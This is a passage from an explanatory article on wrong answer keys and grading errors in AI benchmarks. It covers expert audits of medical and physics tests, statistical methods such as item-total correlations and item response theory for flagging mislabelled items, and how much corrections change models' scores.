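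Zhao, Shi and Shi (2026) got a very different result in *AutoVerifier*. They compared the verdicts of AutoVerifier, a program that decides whether a model's answer matches a reference answer, with the labels in four test sets, and reviewed 80 of the remaining disagreements, 20 from each set. They attributed 27 to AutoVerifier and 53 to ambiguity or faulty annotation, which included ambiguous or underspecified reference answers, several valid answers, and probable mistakes in the label or reference. One source of ambiguity is numerical precision. The answer 1 + 3.14 is wrong if the question requires exactly 1 + π, but it may be fine in an applied problem.

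Part of the gap between 6% and 66% arises because AutoVerifier disagreed with only about 7% of the labels, while the Korean models missed about 26% of their questions. But the reviewers had also built AutoVerifier, and they could see both its verdict and the label. They hid only the rule behind each verdict and how they had developed it. This gives some protection against bias, but reviewers could still favour their own program in a close case.

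### The physicians' review of MedQA

MedQA's test set has 1,273 four-option questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Google researchers reviewed all of them while testing a medical model, Med-Gemini, and reported the results in *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine* (2024). At least three US physicians answered each question, judged whether its key was correct and noted any missing information. The researchers then repeatedly drew committees of three from these physicians and counted the faults that all three members agreed on. On average, 3.8% of the questions had missing information, 2.9% probably had a wrong key, and 0.7% were ambiguous.

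These rates depend strongly on the voting rule. When the researchers let a majority decide, they discarded up to 20.9% of the questions.

Removing the questions with missing information or probable wrong keys raised Med-Gemini's accuracy only from 91.1% to 91.8%. By rough arithmetic, about 16 of the model's 113 or so answers marked wrong were on the roughly 85 questions removed. The model was marked wrong more often on these questions than on the others, but it still matched the key on about four in five of the questions the physicians had rejected. Some of those questions may have been answerable without the missing figure. The physicians may have been wrong about others, or the model may have seen the keys in training. A committee's vote can't distinguish between these explanations, so each question would need its own review.

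For *MedicalAgentsBench for Complex Medical Reasoning* (2025), medical students checked questions from several existing benchmarks and removed the bad ones. One of the removed questions, from a set called MedExQA, asks which cranial nerve is associated with chewing. The answer key gave the glossopharyngeal nerve, but the trigeminal nerve supplies the main chewing muscles. A reviewer can confirm a wrong key like this in an anatomy textbook.

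Error rates seem to be higher for medical calculations. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) describes a check of MedCalc-Bench, whose answers are mostly numbers. The researchers had language models recalculate the answers, and the models reached a clear majority on 887 of the 1,047 test questions. In 220 cases the new answer differed from the original by more than 5%, and in another 66 the models concluded that no answer was possible. Together these cases make up 27.3% of the test, close to the 26.6% error rate found by an earlier audit in the same project. The agreement is encouraging, although the two audits may have found different errors.

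### How far to trust the reviewers

A single expert is often wrong. In *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Prem, Kuppa and colleagues (2026) gave five board-certified physicians 90 questions from MedEvalArena, a medical test that language models write and check. Only one physician answered each of 30 questions, and these answers matched the key 73% of the time. Two physicians answered each of the other 60, with a third breaking the tie when they disagreed, and the resulting answers matched the key 92% of the time.

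The double-rated questions don't seem to have been much easier. The two physicians agreed on 41 of the 60, and the final answer matched the key on 55. This means an individual physician matched the key on 76% to 84% of them, so most of the gain came from the extra opinions. The 73% is also imprecise because it comes from only 30 questions.

The physicians flagged 17 of the 90 questions as possibly inaccurate or illogical, and 16 of these flags came from one physician alone. Another physician, who had access to the medical search tool OpenEvidence, reviewed all 17 and upheld every key. This suggests that one expert's objection is a reason to recheck a question but doesn't establish an error. However, the reviewing physician could have been too willing to accept the keys. Prem and colleagues could test this by planting a few wrong keys among the flagged questions.

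An expert's opinion is stronger evidence when it independently matches the model's answer. In the hypothetical test with 5% wrong keys, suppose an expert is right 80% of the time and spreads any mistakes evenly over the other three options. For the model with a true accuracy of 70%, a marked error has an 11% chance of being spurious. If the expert chooses the same option as the model without seeing the key, that chance rises to 59%. For the model with a true accuracy of 98%, it rises from 71% to 97%. Agreement is weaker evidence if people and models tend to choose the same wrong option. If half of the expert's mistakes match the wrong option chosen by the 70% model, the 59% drops to 49%.

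All of this depends on the expert not having seen the key. Yeadon and colleagues had seven language models review solutions that contained an error and ended in a wrong answer, and told the models that this answer was known to be correct. The share of solutions the models flagged was 66 percentage points lower than when they had the true answer, and 39 points lower than when they had no answer.

The opposite experiment is closer to what happens with a wrong key. The researchers took 50 faultless solutions and told the reviewers that a different, wrong answer was correct. Flagging rose by 58 points, and in 83% of the newly flagged cases, the reviewers placed the supposed error at a step inside the solution rather than just objecting to the conclusion. A reviewer who sees a wrong key can likewise find a mistake in a model's sound reasoning and give a specific, convincing reason for marking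 it wrong.

People may not be swayed as strongly as these models were, but they have similar weaknesses. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *FindTheFlaws*, warn that as questions get harder, judges may become more prone to confirmation bias and to fluency bias, the tendency to believe an explanation because it reads well. Today's models write fluent explanations for wrong answers as well as right ones. Still, reviewers would lose useful help if they never saw the model's writing. Recchia and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which people found about 50% more flaws in summaries when they could read a model's criticisms.

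A good compromise is for the expert to commit to an answer before reading the model's explanation. Whoever settles a disagreement can then see the competing answers without knowing which is the key. Yeadon and colleagues did something similar when they combined labels from physicists and models. The lead author resolved the conflicts without knowing who or what had produced each label.

Reviewers should also check answers that people marked as correct. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026) examined disagreements between a model judge and human annotators over errors in open-ended medical answers. Adjudicators found a real error in 51 of the 65 sections where only the model had flagged one, and in 32 of the 59 where only the annotators had.

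## Finding suspect questions from the answers of many models

Paying experts to review every item is usually too expensive, since MMLU alone has 14,042 test questions. Researchers can use leaderboard data to decide which items to review first, because the data already include how dozens of models did on every item.

Stronger models should match the key more often than weaker ones if the question is sound, and less often if the key is wrong. Suppose a question has four options and a model's mistakes are spread evenly over the three wrong ones. A model that is right 40% of the time then matches a wrong key 20% of the time, while a model that is right 98% of the time matches it less than 1% of the time. So a question is worth reviewing if strong models match its key less often than weak ones.

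The table shows five invented models' answers to three invented items. A tick means that the answer matches the key.

| Model | Score on the whole test | Item 1 (key A) | Item 2 (key D) | Item 3 (key B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | A ✓ | D ✓ | C |
| 2 | 90% | A ✓ | B | C |
| 3 | 80% | A ✓ | A | B ✓ |
| 4 | 65% | C | B | D |
| 5 | 50% | D | C | B ✓ |

Only one model matched the key on item 2, but it was the best one, so the item is probably hard. More models matched the key on item 3, but the two best models both chose C instead, so it is the one to review. Five models are far too few to rely on, though. If all five were guessing, the top two would miss an item while at least one of the others matched its key about a third of the time.

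### Counting the models that disagree with the key

The simplest method is to flag questions that nearly every model missed, which is how McGee and colleagues found two wrong keys in a statistics exam. *From Small to Large* (2026) lists 107 medical questions that all twelve tested models missed. One depends on a missing figure. In another, every model chose to assess the patient and call for help, but the keyed answer is to check the pulse. In a third, the keyed option is garbled. No clinician reviewed the 107 questions, so the paper only recommends checking them.

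Looking for questions that every model misses works poorly with a large group of models, because some weak model will usually match a wrong key by luck. Suppose each model has a 15% chance of matching a particular wrong key. Twelve models would all miss it about one time in seven, but 52 models would all miss it only about once in 5,000. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) found no question that every model missed among 130 GPQA Diamond questions answered by all 52 models. This is very little evidence that the 130 keys are right. When Chen removed the options from 79 of the questions and asked for written answers, there were 10 questions that every model missed.

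Counting only the strongest models' disagreements with the key finds wrong labels more reliably than counting every model's. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Sander Land and Daniel Bikel ranked about 19,000 benchmark items by several methods. Of the top 200 items, 73.5% were mislabelled when the ranking counted how many of all 114 models disagreed with the key, and 91.5% when it counted only the ten strongest. Weak models get many correctly labelled items wrong, so their disagreement mostly adds noise.

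### Correlations between items

Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, use correlations, which don't require anyone to decide which models count as strong. Let $X_j$ be 1 for each model that matched the key on item $j$ and 0 for each that didn't, and let $S$ be the models' total scores. The item-total correlation is

$$r_j = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(X_j, S)}{\sigma_{X_j}\,\sigma_S}$$

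where Cov is the covariance and $\sigma$ the standard deviation. In the invented table, it is 0.91 for item 1, 0.57 for item 2 and −0.54 for item 3.

The argument that $r_j$ should be positive starts from the common practice of reporting one average score per model. If that score really captures everything the test can show about a model's ability, then the chance that model $i$ answers item $j$ correctly must have the form

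$$P(X_{ij} = 1) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - z_j)}}$$

where $\theta_i$ is the model's ability and $z_j$ the item's difficulty. This is called the Rasch model. On every item, the chance of success rises with the same ability, so models that do well on one item should tend to do well on the others. An item that correlates negatively with the rest breaks the pattern.

Truong and colleagues mainly compare items in pairs. For any two items, they count the models that got both right ($n_{11}$), only the first ($n_{10}$), only the second ($n_{01}$) and neither ($n_{00}$). They then imagine that each right or wrong mark comes from a hidden continuous score that either does or doesn't reach a threshold. The tetrachoric correlation is the correlation between the two hidden scores that would best explain the four counts, and it has the same sign as

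$$n_{11}\,n_{00} - n_{10}\,n_{01}$$

For items 1 and 2 in the table this is 1 × 2 − 2 × 0 = 2, and for items 1 and 3 it is 1 × 1 − 2 × 1 = −1. An item's final score is its average tetrachoric correlation with all other items, and reviewers check the items with the lowest averages first. A third statistic, item scalability, sums an item's covariances with all other items and compares the total with the one expected by chance.

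The researchers applied the tetrachoric method to nine benchmarks, using answers from 40 to 91 models for each. People with relevant expertise then reviewed the 50 most suspicious questions in each benchmark. On the benchmark where the method worked best, 84% of the 50 had a real flaw. One of these was a computer security question asking which of four options is not a classic security property. The key is "availability", but the three classic properties are confidentiality, integrity and availability, so the answer should be "correctness".

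The 84% includes ambiguous questions and grader errors as well as wrong keys. For GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the scoring script accepted $7 but not $7.00. When a reviewer checked the first 100 GSM8K questions, about 30 had a flaw, and nearly all of those were grader errors. Picking GSM8K questions at random would therefore find a flaw about 30% of the time. Most of the other benchmarks have no such baseline, because the reviewers only saw flagged questions.

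Some of the verdicts are also debatable. One high-school question asks test-takers to factor 36 − 9x², and the options include (6 − 3x)(6 + 3x), (−3x + 6)(3x + 6) and 9(2 − x)(2 + x). All three are correct, but only the last, which is the key, is factored completely. Truong and colleagues class the key as incorrect. The question is better described as having several correct options and a key that relies on an unwritten convention, as "bacterial pneumonia" relies on the convention of choosing the most specific diagnosis.

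A negative correlation can also mean that an item tests something different from the rest of the benchmark. AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark, has a prompt in heavy slang that asks for a scheming character who is a "South Asian bird tech entrepreneur". Models that didn't realise "bird" meant a woman wrote about actual birds, avoided the offensive stereotype, and scored better than models that understood. That prompt is a poor test of safety, but a sound question could also produce negative correlations, such as a chemistry question in a benchmark made up mostly of law.

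These statistics can also mislead. An item that nearly every model gets right can't have a high item-total correlation, and tetrachoric estimates become unstable when one of the four counts is zero, as with items 1 and 2 above. A model's answering habits can also create correlations. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, studied 24 models and found that, after overall skill, the largest pattern in their errors was a preference for certain answer letters, which came mostly from one very small model. Rotating the options would expose this preference, because it stays with the letter.

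In tests on GSM8K, Truong and colleagues found more flawed questions among the 50 top-ranked questions when they used more models from more companies. They recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organizations.

### Fitting a curve to each item

Land and Bikel use item response theory, which testing experts developed to separate the ability of exam candidates from the difficulty of questions. For each item $i$, they fit a curve that gives the probability that a model $m$ with ability $\theta_m$ matches the key:

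$$P(y_{im} = 1) = c_i + (d_i - c_i)\,\frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_i(\theta_m - b_i)}}$$

The curve has four parameters:

- $b$ is the difficulty, the ability at which the curve is halfway between its two ends.
- $a$ is the discrimination, or how steeply the curve changes around that point.
- $c$ is the probability that a very weak model matches the key. It is about 0.25 for guessing among four options, and lower if a distractor attracts weak models.
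- $d$ is the ceiling, the probability that an extremely strong model matches the key.

On a sound item, $d$ should be close to 1. If the key is wrong, better models move away from it and $d$ falls towards 0. With $a = 2$, $b = 0$ and $c = 0.25$, the two kinds of curve look like this:

| Ability of the model | Chance of matching the key if d = 1 | Chance of matching the key if d = 0 |
|---|---|---|
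| −2 | 26% | 25% |
| −1 | 34% | 22% |
| 0 | 63% | 13% |
| 1 | 91% | 3% |
| 2 | 99% | 0.4% |

Estimates of $d$ don't give much of a ranking for picking out the lowest-valued items to review, because they bunch at the two ends, with 12,357 of the 19,164 items above 0.999 and 151 below 0.001. The fitting procedure can also get stuck on a poor solution. One mislabelled item got $d = 0.73$ although a falling curve fitted its answers better.

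Land and Bikel instead fit each item twice, once with the ceiling fixed at 1 and once with it fixed at 0, and compare how well the two curves explain the models' marks:

$$\Delta\ell_i = \ell_i(d_i = 0) - \ell_i(d_i = 1)$$

Here $\ell$ is the average log-likelihood per model, which is higher when the observed marks are more probable under the curve. A positive $\Delta\ell$ means that the falling curve fits better.

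For example, suppose the five invented models have abilities of 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2, from best to worst. On item 3, only the third and fifth matched the key. Multiplying the probabilities in each of the two columns above shows that this result is about 176 times as probable under the falling curve as under the rising one, so $\Delta\ell$ is ln(176)/5, or about 1.03. In practice the difference would be smaller, because the method readjusts $a$, $b$ and $c$ for each curve, and an almost flat rising curve would fit these five marks fairly well.

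The researchers measured the models' abilities using only the 16,300 items on which stronger models clearly did better than weaker ones. This keeps the suspicious items from distorting the scale. They also left out models whose results were nearly identical to another model's.

Of the 200 items with the highest $\Delta\ell$, 95% had wrong labels. Of all 874 items flagged by a positive $\Delta\ell$, 81% were either mislabelled or a matter of opinion, compared with 3% of the unflagged items.

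However, the reference labels behind these figures came from GPT-5.4 rather than from experts. GPT-5.4 read several strong models' arguments for and against each key and decided which side was right. The method flags items on which strong models reject the key, so a strong model is not an independent judge of whether the method works. Removing GPT-5.4 from the 114 models did not change the share of correct flags in the top 100, but the other strong models probably make many of the same mistakes. The researchers reviewed the highest-ranked items by hand and found that GPT-5.4 caught many real errors but sometimes defended a label when both answers were acceptable. The 95% figure also excludes items that GPT-5.4 classed as subjective.

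The result mainly concerns questions that ask which of two or more chatbot responses is better, rather than ordinary multiple-choice questions. Four of the seven benchmarks are of this kind, and they supplied 842 of the 874 flagged items. The other 32 came from GPQA Diamond and from multiple-choice versions of two mathematics benchmarks. Some of the flagged mathematics questions listed the same answer twice. One gave the point (4, π) as both option A and option C, differing only by an extra space.

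Errors in multiple-choice benchmarks have carried over into response-comparison sets that reused them. One MMLU-Pro question is how far a hawk's dropped prey travels along its curved path to the ground. The correct answer, 209.1 metres, is among the ten options, but the key is 198.7. JudgeBench, a benchmark for models that grade other models, copied the question and its key. The models have to choose the better of two responses, one answering 198.7 and the other 202.7, although both are wrong.

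Counting disagreement among the ten strongest models worked almost as well as fitting curves in the top 200 questions, where 183 of its flags (91.5%) were correct, against 190 for the curves. The curves had a clearer lead in the top 100, with 98% against 89%, but this depended on having many models. With 29 models the curves scored 90%, and with seven they scored 71%. That was slightly worse than counting how many of the seven disagreed, so someone with results from only a few models might as well count.

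### Replacing the distractors with city names

Song and Park (2026), in *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes*, look at the probability that a model gives to each option as well as at its choice. They set aside the option the model chose, rescale the probabilities of the others so that they add up to 1, and calculate the normalized residual entropy:

$$H_{\text{norm}} = \frac{-\sum_{i} P'(x_i)\,\log_2 P'(x_i)}{\log_2(k-1)}$$

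where $k$ is the number of options and $P'(x_i)$ is the rescaled probability of option $x_i$. If a model gives its choice 70% and the other three options 10% each, the result is 1. If it gives the others 28%, 1% and 1%, the result is about 0.27, because a single rival gets almost all the remaining probability. One might expect this low value for nested options like "mammal" and "toothed whale". But the items with low values for one model were not the ones with low values for another, so Song and Park use the measure only to compare whole benchmarks.

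One way to find individual suspect items is to replace every distractor with the name of a city and flag the item if models still miss it. A trial of this method with three small models, on 1,000 items from each of four benchmarks, flagged 30 items. The city names caused 21 of these failures. For instance, if a question asks which option is not a mammal, every city is a correct answer. The other nine items seemed to have real faults, including three wrong answer keys.

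Gema and colleagues' experts had already checked 373 of the MMLU items for MMLU-Redux and found nine flawed. The city test flagged two items, both among the nine, for a recall of 0.22. When Song and Park also used GPT-4o-mini to look for unclear questions and options, they flagged 11 items and caught four of the nine, for a recall of 0.44. Nine flawed items are too few to measure recall well, so the true recall in the second case could be anywhere from about 0.14 to 0.79.

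A more basic reason to expect low recall for wrong keys is that the test removes the correct answer along with the distractors. If the key for potassium's chemical symbol is P instead of K, and the other options become Oslo, Lyon and Turin, any competent model will choose P because it is the only chemical symbol left. Most wrong keys would therefore pass. The test would miss nested options for the same reason, since "toothed whale" is easy to pick from a list of cities.

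### When the models are wrong together

*From Small to Large* distinguishes possibly defective questions from hard ones by whether the models agree on an answer that differs from the key. This is a reasonable clue, but models often agree on wrong answers to sound questions too.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. When models missed a question, on average 87% of them chose the same wrong option. The majority's answer matched the key on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model matched it on 90.5%. So on at least 6% of the questions, the best model matched the key and the majority didn't. Unless the best model had memorised the keys, the majority was probably wrong on most of those, and changing the keys to match the majority would have made the test less accurate.

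In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found the same tendency on a much larger scale. They compared 71 models' answers to MMLU questions on a Stanford leaderboard. When two models were both marked wrong, they chose the same option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. More accurate models agreed more often in these cases, even when different companies had built them.

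Wrong keys could explain part of this. Two strong models that both choose the true answer to a wrongly keyed item count as agreeing on an error. In the hypothetical test from earlier, where 5% of the keys are wrong, two models with a true accuracy of 70% would agree on 43% of the items both were marked wrong on, even if their real mistakes were unrelated. For two models with a true accuracy of 98%, the figure would be 97%. So agreement could rise with accuracy even if strong models don't share more misconceptions.

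But wrong keys can't explain all of this agreement. Two of the models, one from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both missed. Those questions make up about 22% of the test, far more than MMLU's share of wrong keys. An audit should count two such models as one vote.

Some questions seem to be hard for every model, so checking that each pair of models is reasonably independent isn't enough either. Chen found 17 of 330 open-ended mathematics problems that all 67 models in one comparison failed, about 2.5 times as many as expected from the correlations between pairs.

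A single tempting distractor can produce the same pattern as a wrong key, and this may have happened on the six GPQA Diamond questions that Land and Bikel's method flagged. One asks for the ratio of silicon atoms in the outer layers of two stars. The key is about 12.6, but the models' leading alternative was about 3.9. An astronomer could settle this by doing the calculation. Another asks which pitfalls in genetic data analysis most often cause errors that are hard to spot. The key lists two, and the models' leading alternative adds a third. Choosing between these answers seems more a matter of professional judgement.

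Land and Bikel counted all six as false alarms because they assumed that every GPQA key was correct, but some keys may be wrong. Recchia and colleagues had experts review the 198 Diamond questions and marked seven as unreliable because the experts disagreed with the question writers. For several of the seven, one of the original GPQA validators had also doubted the answer. Checking whether any of the six are among these seven would be an easy way to test the method.

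Results from later models may also distinguish tempting distractors from wrong keys. If the item is sound, the best models should eventually stop choosing the distractor and start matching the key, whereas they should keep rejecting a wrong key. Land and Bikel suggest rerunning their calculation as stronger models appear, which requires only the new models' marks.

Using models to choose what experts review can bias the corrections, even if the experts are careful. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) corrected a benchmark in which models pick the dictionary sense of a word in a sentence. A panel of models flagged 363 of its 4,917 items, and three lexicographers then reviewed these without being told which sense was the key. They changed 211 labels and removed 56 items. As Philippov and colleagues point out, a label could only change if the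 models had disputed it, so every correction moved the benchmark towards an answer that at least one strong model preferred. Wrong labels that the models agreed with stayed in. An item also needed objections from six of eight versions of GPT-5.5, which is closer to one independent check than to eight. A random sample of the unflagged items would have shown how many errors the panel missed.

### Faults that leave no trace in the answers

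Comparing models' answers cannot reveal a wrong key if every model matches it. This could happen if the models learned from the same outdated textbook as the question writer. In Epstein's rheumatic fever question, most models gave the current rule, so the wrong key was easy to notice. If all of them had been trained before the guideline changed, they would have given the old rule and the item would have looked sound. A wrong key also looks less suspicious the more often strong models have seen it, because they may have memorised it.

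Correlations and fitted curves also can't assess an item that every model misses, because strong and weak models do equally badly on it. Such items need a separate check. Land and Bikel had to remove 27 of them before fitting their curves. They then read each one and judged 22 to be mislabelled and five to be a matter of taste. All 27 came from benchmarks that compare chatbot responses, so the mislabelled share could be very different for exam questions.

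Nested options are usually hard to detect from models' answers. For the pneumonia item, let $q$ again be the probability that a model that knows the answer picks the key, "bacterial pneumonia". As models get stronger, the rate at which they match the key moves from 25%, the rate for guessing, toward $q$. If $q$ is 50%, the rate rises, just as it would on a hard but sound item. If $q$ is 25%, the rate stays flat. It falls enough to look suspicious only if $q$ is well below 25%, which means that strong models clearly prefer the broader option. An estimated ceiling near 0.5 would be a clue, but comparing only $d = 1$ with $d = 0$ ignores the ceiling.

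Land and Bikel's results fit this. Items with duplicate options, unclear conventions or two nearly equal answers were mostly near the bottom of their list of flagged items, where the share of clear errors was also lower. Land and Bikel had already removed another 137 items because the most popular answer to each was tied or invalid.

When strong models agree on the level of detail, the method can work very well. One item in Philippov and colleagues' benchmark asks for the meaning of "week" in a sentence about talks during "the past week". The key, a period of seven days starting on Sunday, was too specific for the text. All three lexicographers and all three leading models chose the broader sense, any period of seven consecutive days, because nothing in the sentence suggests that the week started on a Sunday.

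### Agreement with wrong keys as a sign of contamination

Wrong keys can also help detect contamination, which is when a model has seen a test's answers in training. When a key is wrong, a strong model should usually give a different answer, so one that keeps matching wrong keys may be contaminated.

Land and Bikel checked six reward models for spurious successes, in which a model is marked correct for agreeing with a wrong label. Developers use reward models to score other models' responses during training. On the response-comparison benchmarks, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B agreed with 78% of the labels that their method had flagged as wrong, while the others agreed with 38%. A gap that large is unlikely to be chance, and it means that part of the Skywork model's high benchmark score comes from spurious successes.

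Contamination is a plausible cause, because the model's developers trained it on 40 million pairs of responses drawn from public data, and the benchmarks use some of the same sources. But the developers haven't released that data, so outsiders can't check it for overlap. They may instead have tuned the model to do well on these benchmarks, or trained it on artificial data that imitated them, without training it on the test items themselves.

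The reward model could also have learned the same preferences as the benchmark's builders. Many of the flagged items come from RM-Bench, which sometimes pairs a very short "good" response with a detailed "bad" one containing a planted mistake. Land and Bikel consider the detailed response better when the mistake is minor and the short one is nearly useless. A reward model that strictly penalises any factual mistake would agree with the label even without having seen that label.

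One way to tell memorised labels from shared preferences would be to write new items by the same rules and keep them private. If the model also agreed with the wrong labels on the new items, memorisation couldn't explain that agreement. If its agreement fell to the level of the other reward models, contamination or tuning to the public items would be the better explanation.

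## How far scores and rankings move when the data are corrected

A benchmark score can rise after a correction for three reasons. A better grader may accept right answers that the old one rejected. Reviewers may repair an item by changing its key or clarifying its stem. They may also drop the item. Dropping items can raise a score even if the model gives the same answers, so it matters which of these changes produced a gain.

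### An audit of six physics benchmarks

The largest gains come from an audit led by researchers at Yale. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested leading models on six benchmarks and had physicists work out why answers lost points. All six benchmarks are closed-ended, meaning every question should have one definite final answer. A few questions are multiple-choice, but most ask for a number or a formula.

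UGPhysics, PHYBench and PRISM-Physics draw on existing exercises and exams. Specialists wrote new questions for CMT-Benchmark (on the theory of solids and liquids), CritPt (on research-level problems) and the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam. For CMT-Benchmark and CritPt, the physicists reviewed questions whether or not a model had answered them correctly. For the other four, they reviewed only questions that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol had failed in a separate run.

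| Benchmark | Cases | Genuine errors | Grader errors | Data errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, physics | 98 | 8 | 4 | 86 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 32 | 2 | unknown | 30 |
| CritPt | 26 | 5 | unknown | 21 |
| UGPhysics | 22 | 1 | 3 | 18 |
| PHYBench | 56 | 3 | 40 | 13 |
| PRISM-Physics | 74 | 0 | 48 | 26 |
| **All six** | **308** | **19** | **95** | **194** |

On the three benchmarks drawn from existing exercises, the model was at fault in only 4 of 152 cases. The other 148 were data errors or grader errors.

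A typical grader error comes from a PHYBench question about the tension in a rope. GPT-5.6-Sol answered P/(3√6), and the grading script scored the answer zero even though it equals the key, √6P/18. The data errors include one in a Humanity's Last Exam question, whose author made an arithmetic slip and entered −√2 instead of 2 − √2. Another is in a PRISM-Physics question that asks whether an electron's flight took 330, 66 or 33 nanoseconds but gives no distance or speed.

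Physics PhD students reviewed the questions from the four benchmarks where only failures were checked. Two students reviewed 196 of the 250 questions and disagreed on 56 (29%). A third review settled each disagreement. The main finding doesn't depend much on these cases, because in 34 of them the students disagreed only about whether the grader or the item was at fault. In the other 22, one student blamed the model and the other didn't. Even if the model was at fault in all 22, it made at most 34 genuine errors in the 250 questions.

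A shared bias is harder to rule out, because the students could see the key, the model's response and a preliminary review written by an AI system. A fluent but mistaken argument could have persuaded both students.

### Where the gains came from

Ansari and colleagues ran each model four times per question and averaged the results, except for the original CritPt score, which Artificial Analysis had published as an average of five runs. Multiplying each score by the number of questions gives the average number of right answers, which helps show where the gains came from.

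| Benchmark | Questions | GPT-5.6-Sol's score | Right answers, on average | Main source of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, physics | 202 → 116 | 47.3% → 78.7% | 95.5 → 91.25 | Dropped items |
| UGPhysics | 100 → 82 | 83.0% → 92.1% | 83 → 75.5 | Dropped items |
| PHYBench | 100 → 87 | 26.5% → 90.2% | 26.5 → 78.5 | Grader |
| PRISM-Physics | 100 → 74 | 13.0% → 94.6% | 13 → 70 | Grader |
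| CMT-Benchmark | 50 → 49 | 61.0% → 87.2% | 30.5 → 42.75 | Repaired items |
| CritPt | 70 → 54 | 32.3% → 87.5% | 22.6 → 47.25 | Grader, new keys or test conditions |

The model's score on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 47.3% to 78.7% because the reviewers dropped 86 questions and repaired none. Its average number of right answers fell slightly.

Nobody knows how well GPT-5.6-Sol would do on repaired versions of those 86 questions. Its score on the full set of 202 would be about 45% if it failed them all and about 88% if it solved them all. Ansari and colleagues report that the model often reached a correct solution when the key was wrong, which makes the low end of that range less likely, but they don't say how often.

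Dropping items explains very little of the gain on PHYBench and PRISM-Physics. Even if the models had scored zero on the dropped questions, removing them would have raised the scores by only four or five points. The remaining gains, about 60 and 77 points, came mainly from replacing a rule-based grading script with a language model that recognises equivalent formulas.

CMT-Benchmark gives the clearest evidence about repairs, because the reviewers checked all 50 questions and the grader stayed the same. They repaired 29 questions and dropped one, which accounts for at most 1.2 of the 26 points gained.

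However, the repairs often changed the question as well as the key. In one question, GPT-5.6-Sol had to choose which of four statements about a quantum magnet were true. It chose (a) and (b), but the original key was (a) and (c). The reviewer specified that the magnet was one-dimensional, narrowed two of the statements and changed the key to (a), (b) and (c), which the model then chose. The gain on CMT-Benchmark therefore shows that the model does much better on clear questions, but not how many points it unfairly lost under the original grading.

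The causes of the score change are hardest to separate for CritPt. Its official keys aren't public, so the reviewers solved 56 of the 70 questions themselves and used their own answers as keys. GPT-5.6-Sol scored 82.6% on these 56 before anyone repaired a question. Even if all the right answers behind its published score of 32.3% had been on those 56 questions, it would have scored only 40% on them. So at least 42 points must come from the grader, the new keys or differences in how the model was run. Repairing 19 questions and dropping two added only five more points.

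Anthropic separately corrected CritPt by having experts rewrite 31 problem statements, and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 88.4% on the corrected version. This makes a score in the high eighties more believable, though it isn't a replication because the model and the questions were different.

Even after the corrections, GPT-5.6-Sol succeeded at most once in four attempts on each of 45 questions across the benchmarks. On one, it correctly found three factors, 48, 16 and 128, but added their reciprocals when the question asked for the sum of the factors.

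Multiple-choice tests would avoid most of the grader errors, since equivalent forms such as P/(3√6) and √6P/18 lead to the same letter. Wrong keys would do just as much harm. The effect of a missing assumption would depend on the options. One CritPt question asks for an energy without specifying which of two common conventions to use, and the two answers differ by a factor of four. A model could tell which convention the writer meant if only one of these answers were among the options, but it would have to guess if both were.

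### Written answers and fixed choices

Some studies corrected items without dropping any. Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026), in *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, re-checked two datasets that test whether a model can translate English sentences into logical formulas. A program accepts the model's formula if it is logically equivalent to a reference formula.

Two reviewers checked 275 entries from FOLIO and 100 from MALLS without seeing the tested models' answers. They found incorrect reference formulas in 42.5% of the FOLIO entries and 42% of the MALLS entries. The FOLIO rate is high partly because some entries are stories of about six sentences, and a single mistranslated sentence makes the whole entry incorrect.

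| Model | FOLIO | MALLS |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 50.9% → 74.2% | 66.0% → 86.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 48.4% → 61.5% | 49.0% → 68.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 47.5% → 58.5% | 52.1% → 68.0% |

The gains were 11 to 23 points on FOLIO and 16 to 20 on MALLS. The sentences stayed the same, but Brunello and colleagues also corrected the list of logical symbols that each model had to use, so some of the improvement may come from clearer prompts.

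The correction also widened the gap between the models, as one would expect from fixing wrong keys. Gemma's lead over Qwen on FOLIO grew from 3.4 points to 15.7.

In FOLIO's second task, which is much closer to multiple choice, the model decides whether a conclusion is true, false or unknown given the story. The reviewers corrected 17 of the 202 labels (8.4%), about a fifth of the error rate for the formulas. The lower rate makes sense because people are less likely to make a mistake picking one of three labels than writing a formula. The gains of 11 to 23 points are therefore a poor guide to multiple-choice tests.

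Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) compared several answer formats in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* They made "platinum" versions of fifteen older benchmarks by taking samples, dropping badly written questions and correcting wrong keys, so that a perfect model should be able to score 100%. They then counted the errors that remained.

GSM8K asks for a written number. Dropping 26 of 300 questions and correcting one key reduced the average number of errors per model from 10.1 to 5.2, so flaws in the benchmark had caused about half of the errors. MMLU's high-school mathematics questions are multiple choice. Dropping 2 of 270 and correcting no keys reduced the average only from 20.5 to 19.5.

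The format doesn't explain everything, though. TabFact asks whether a statement about a table is true or false, and faulty items caused 75% of the models' errors on it. Two sets of logic puzzles had no faults, because a program generated them.

Results from other multiple-choice tests vary just as widely. Scores on MMLU's virology questions rose by about 30 points when only sound items counted, while Med-Gemini's score on MedQA rose by 0.7 points. How much a correction changes a score depends mostly on how many items were faulty, which can differ greatly between tests with the same format.

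### Photographs with new labels

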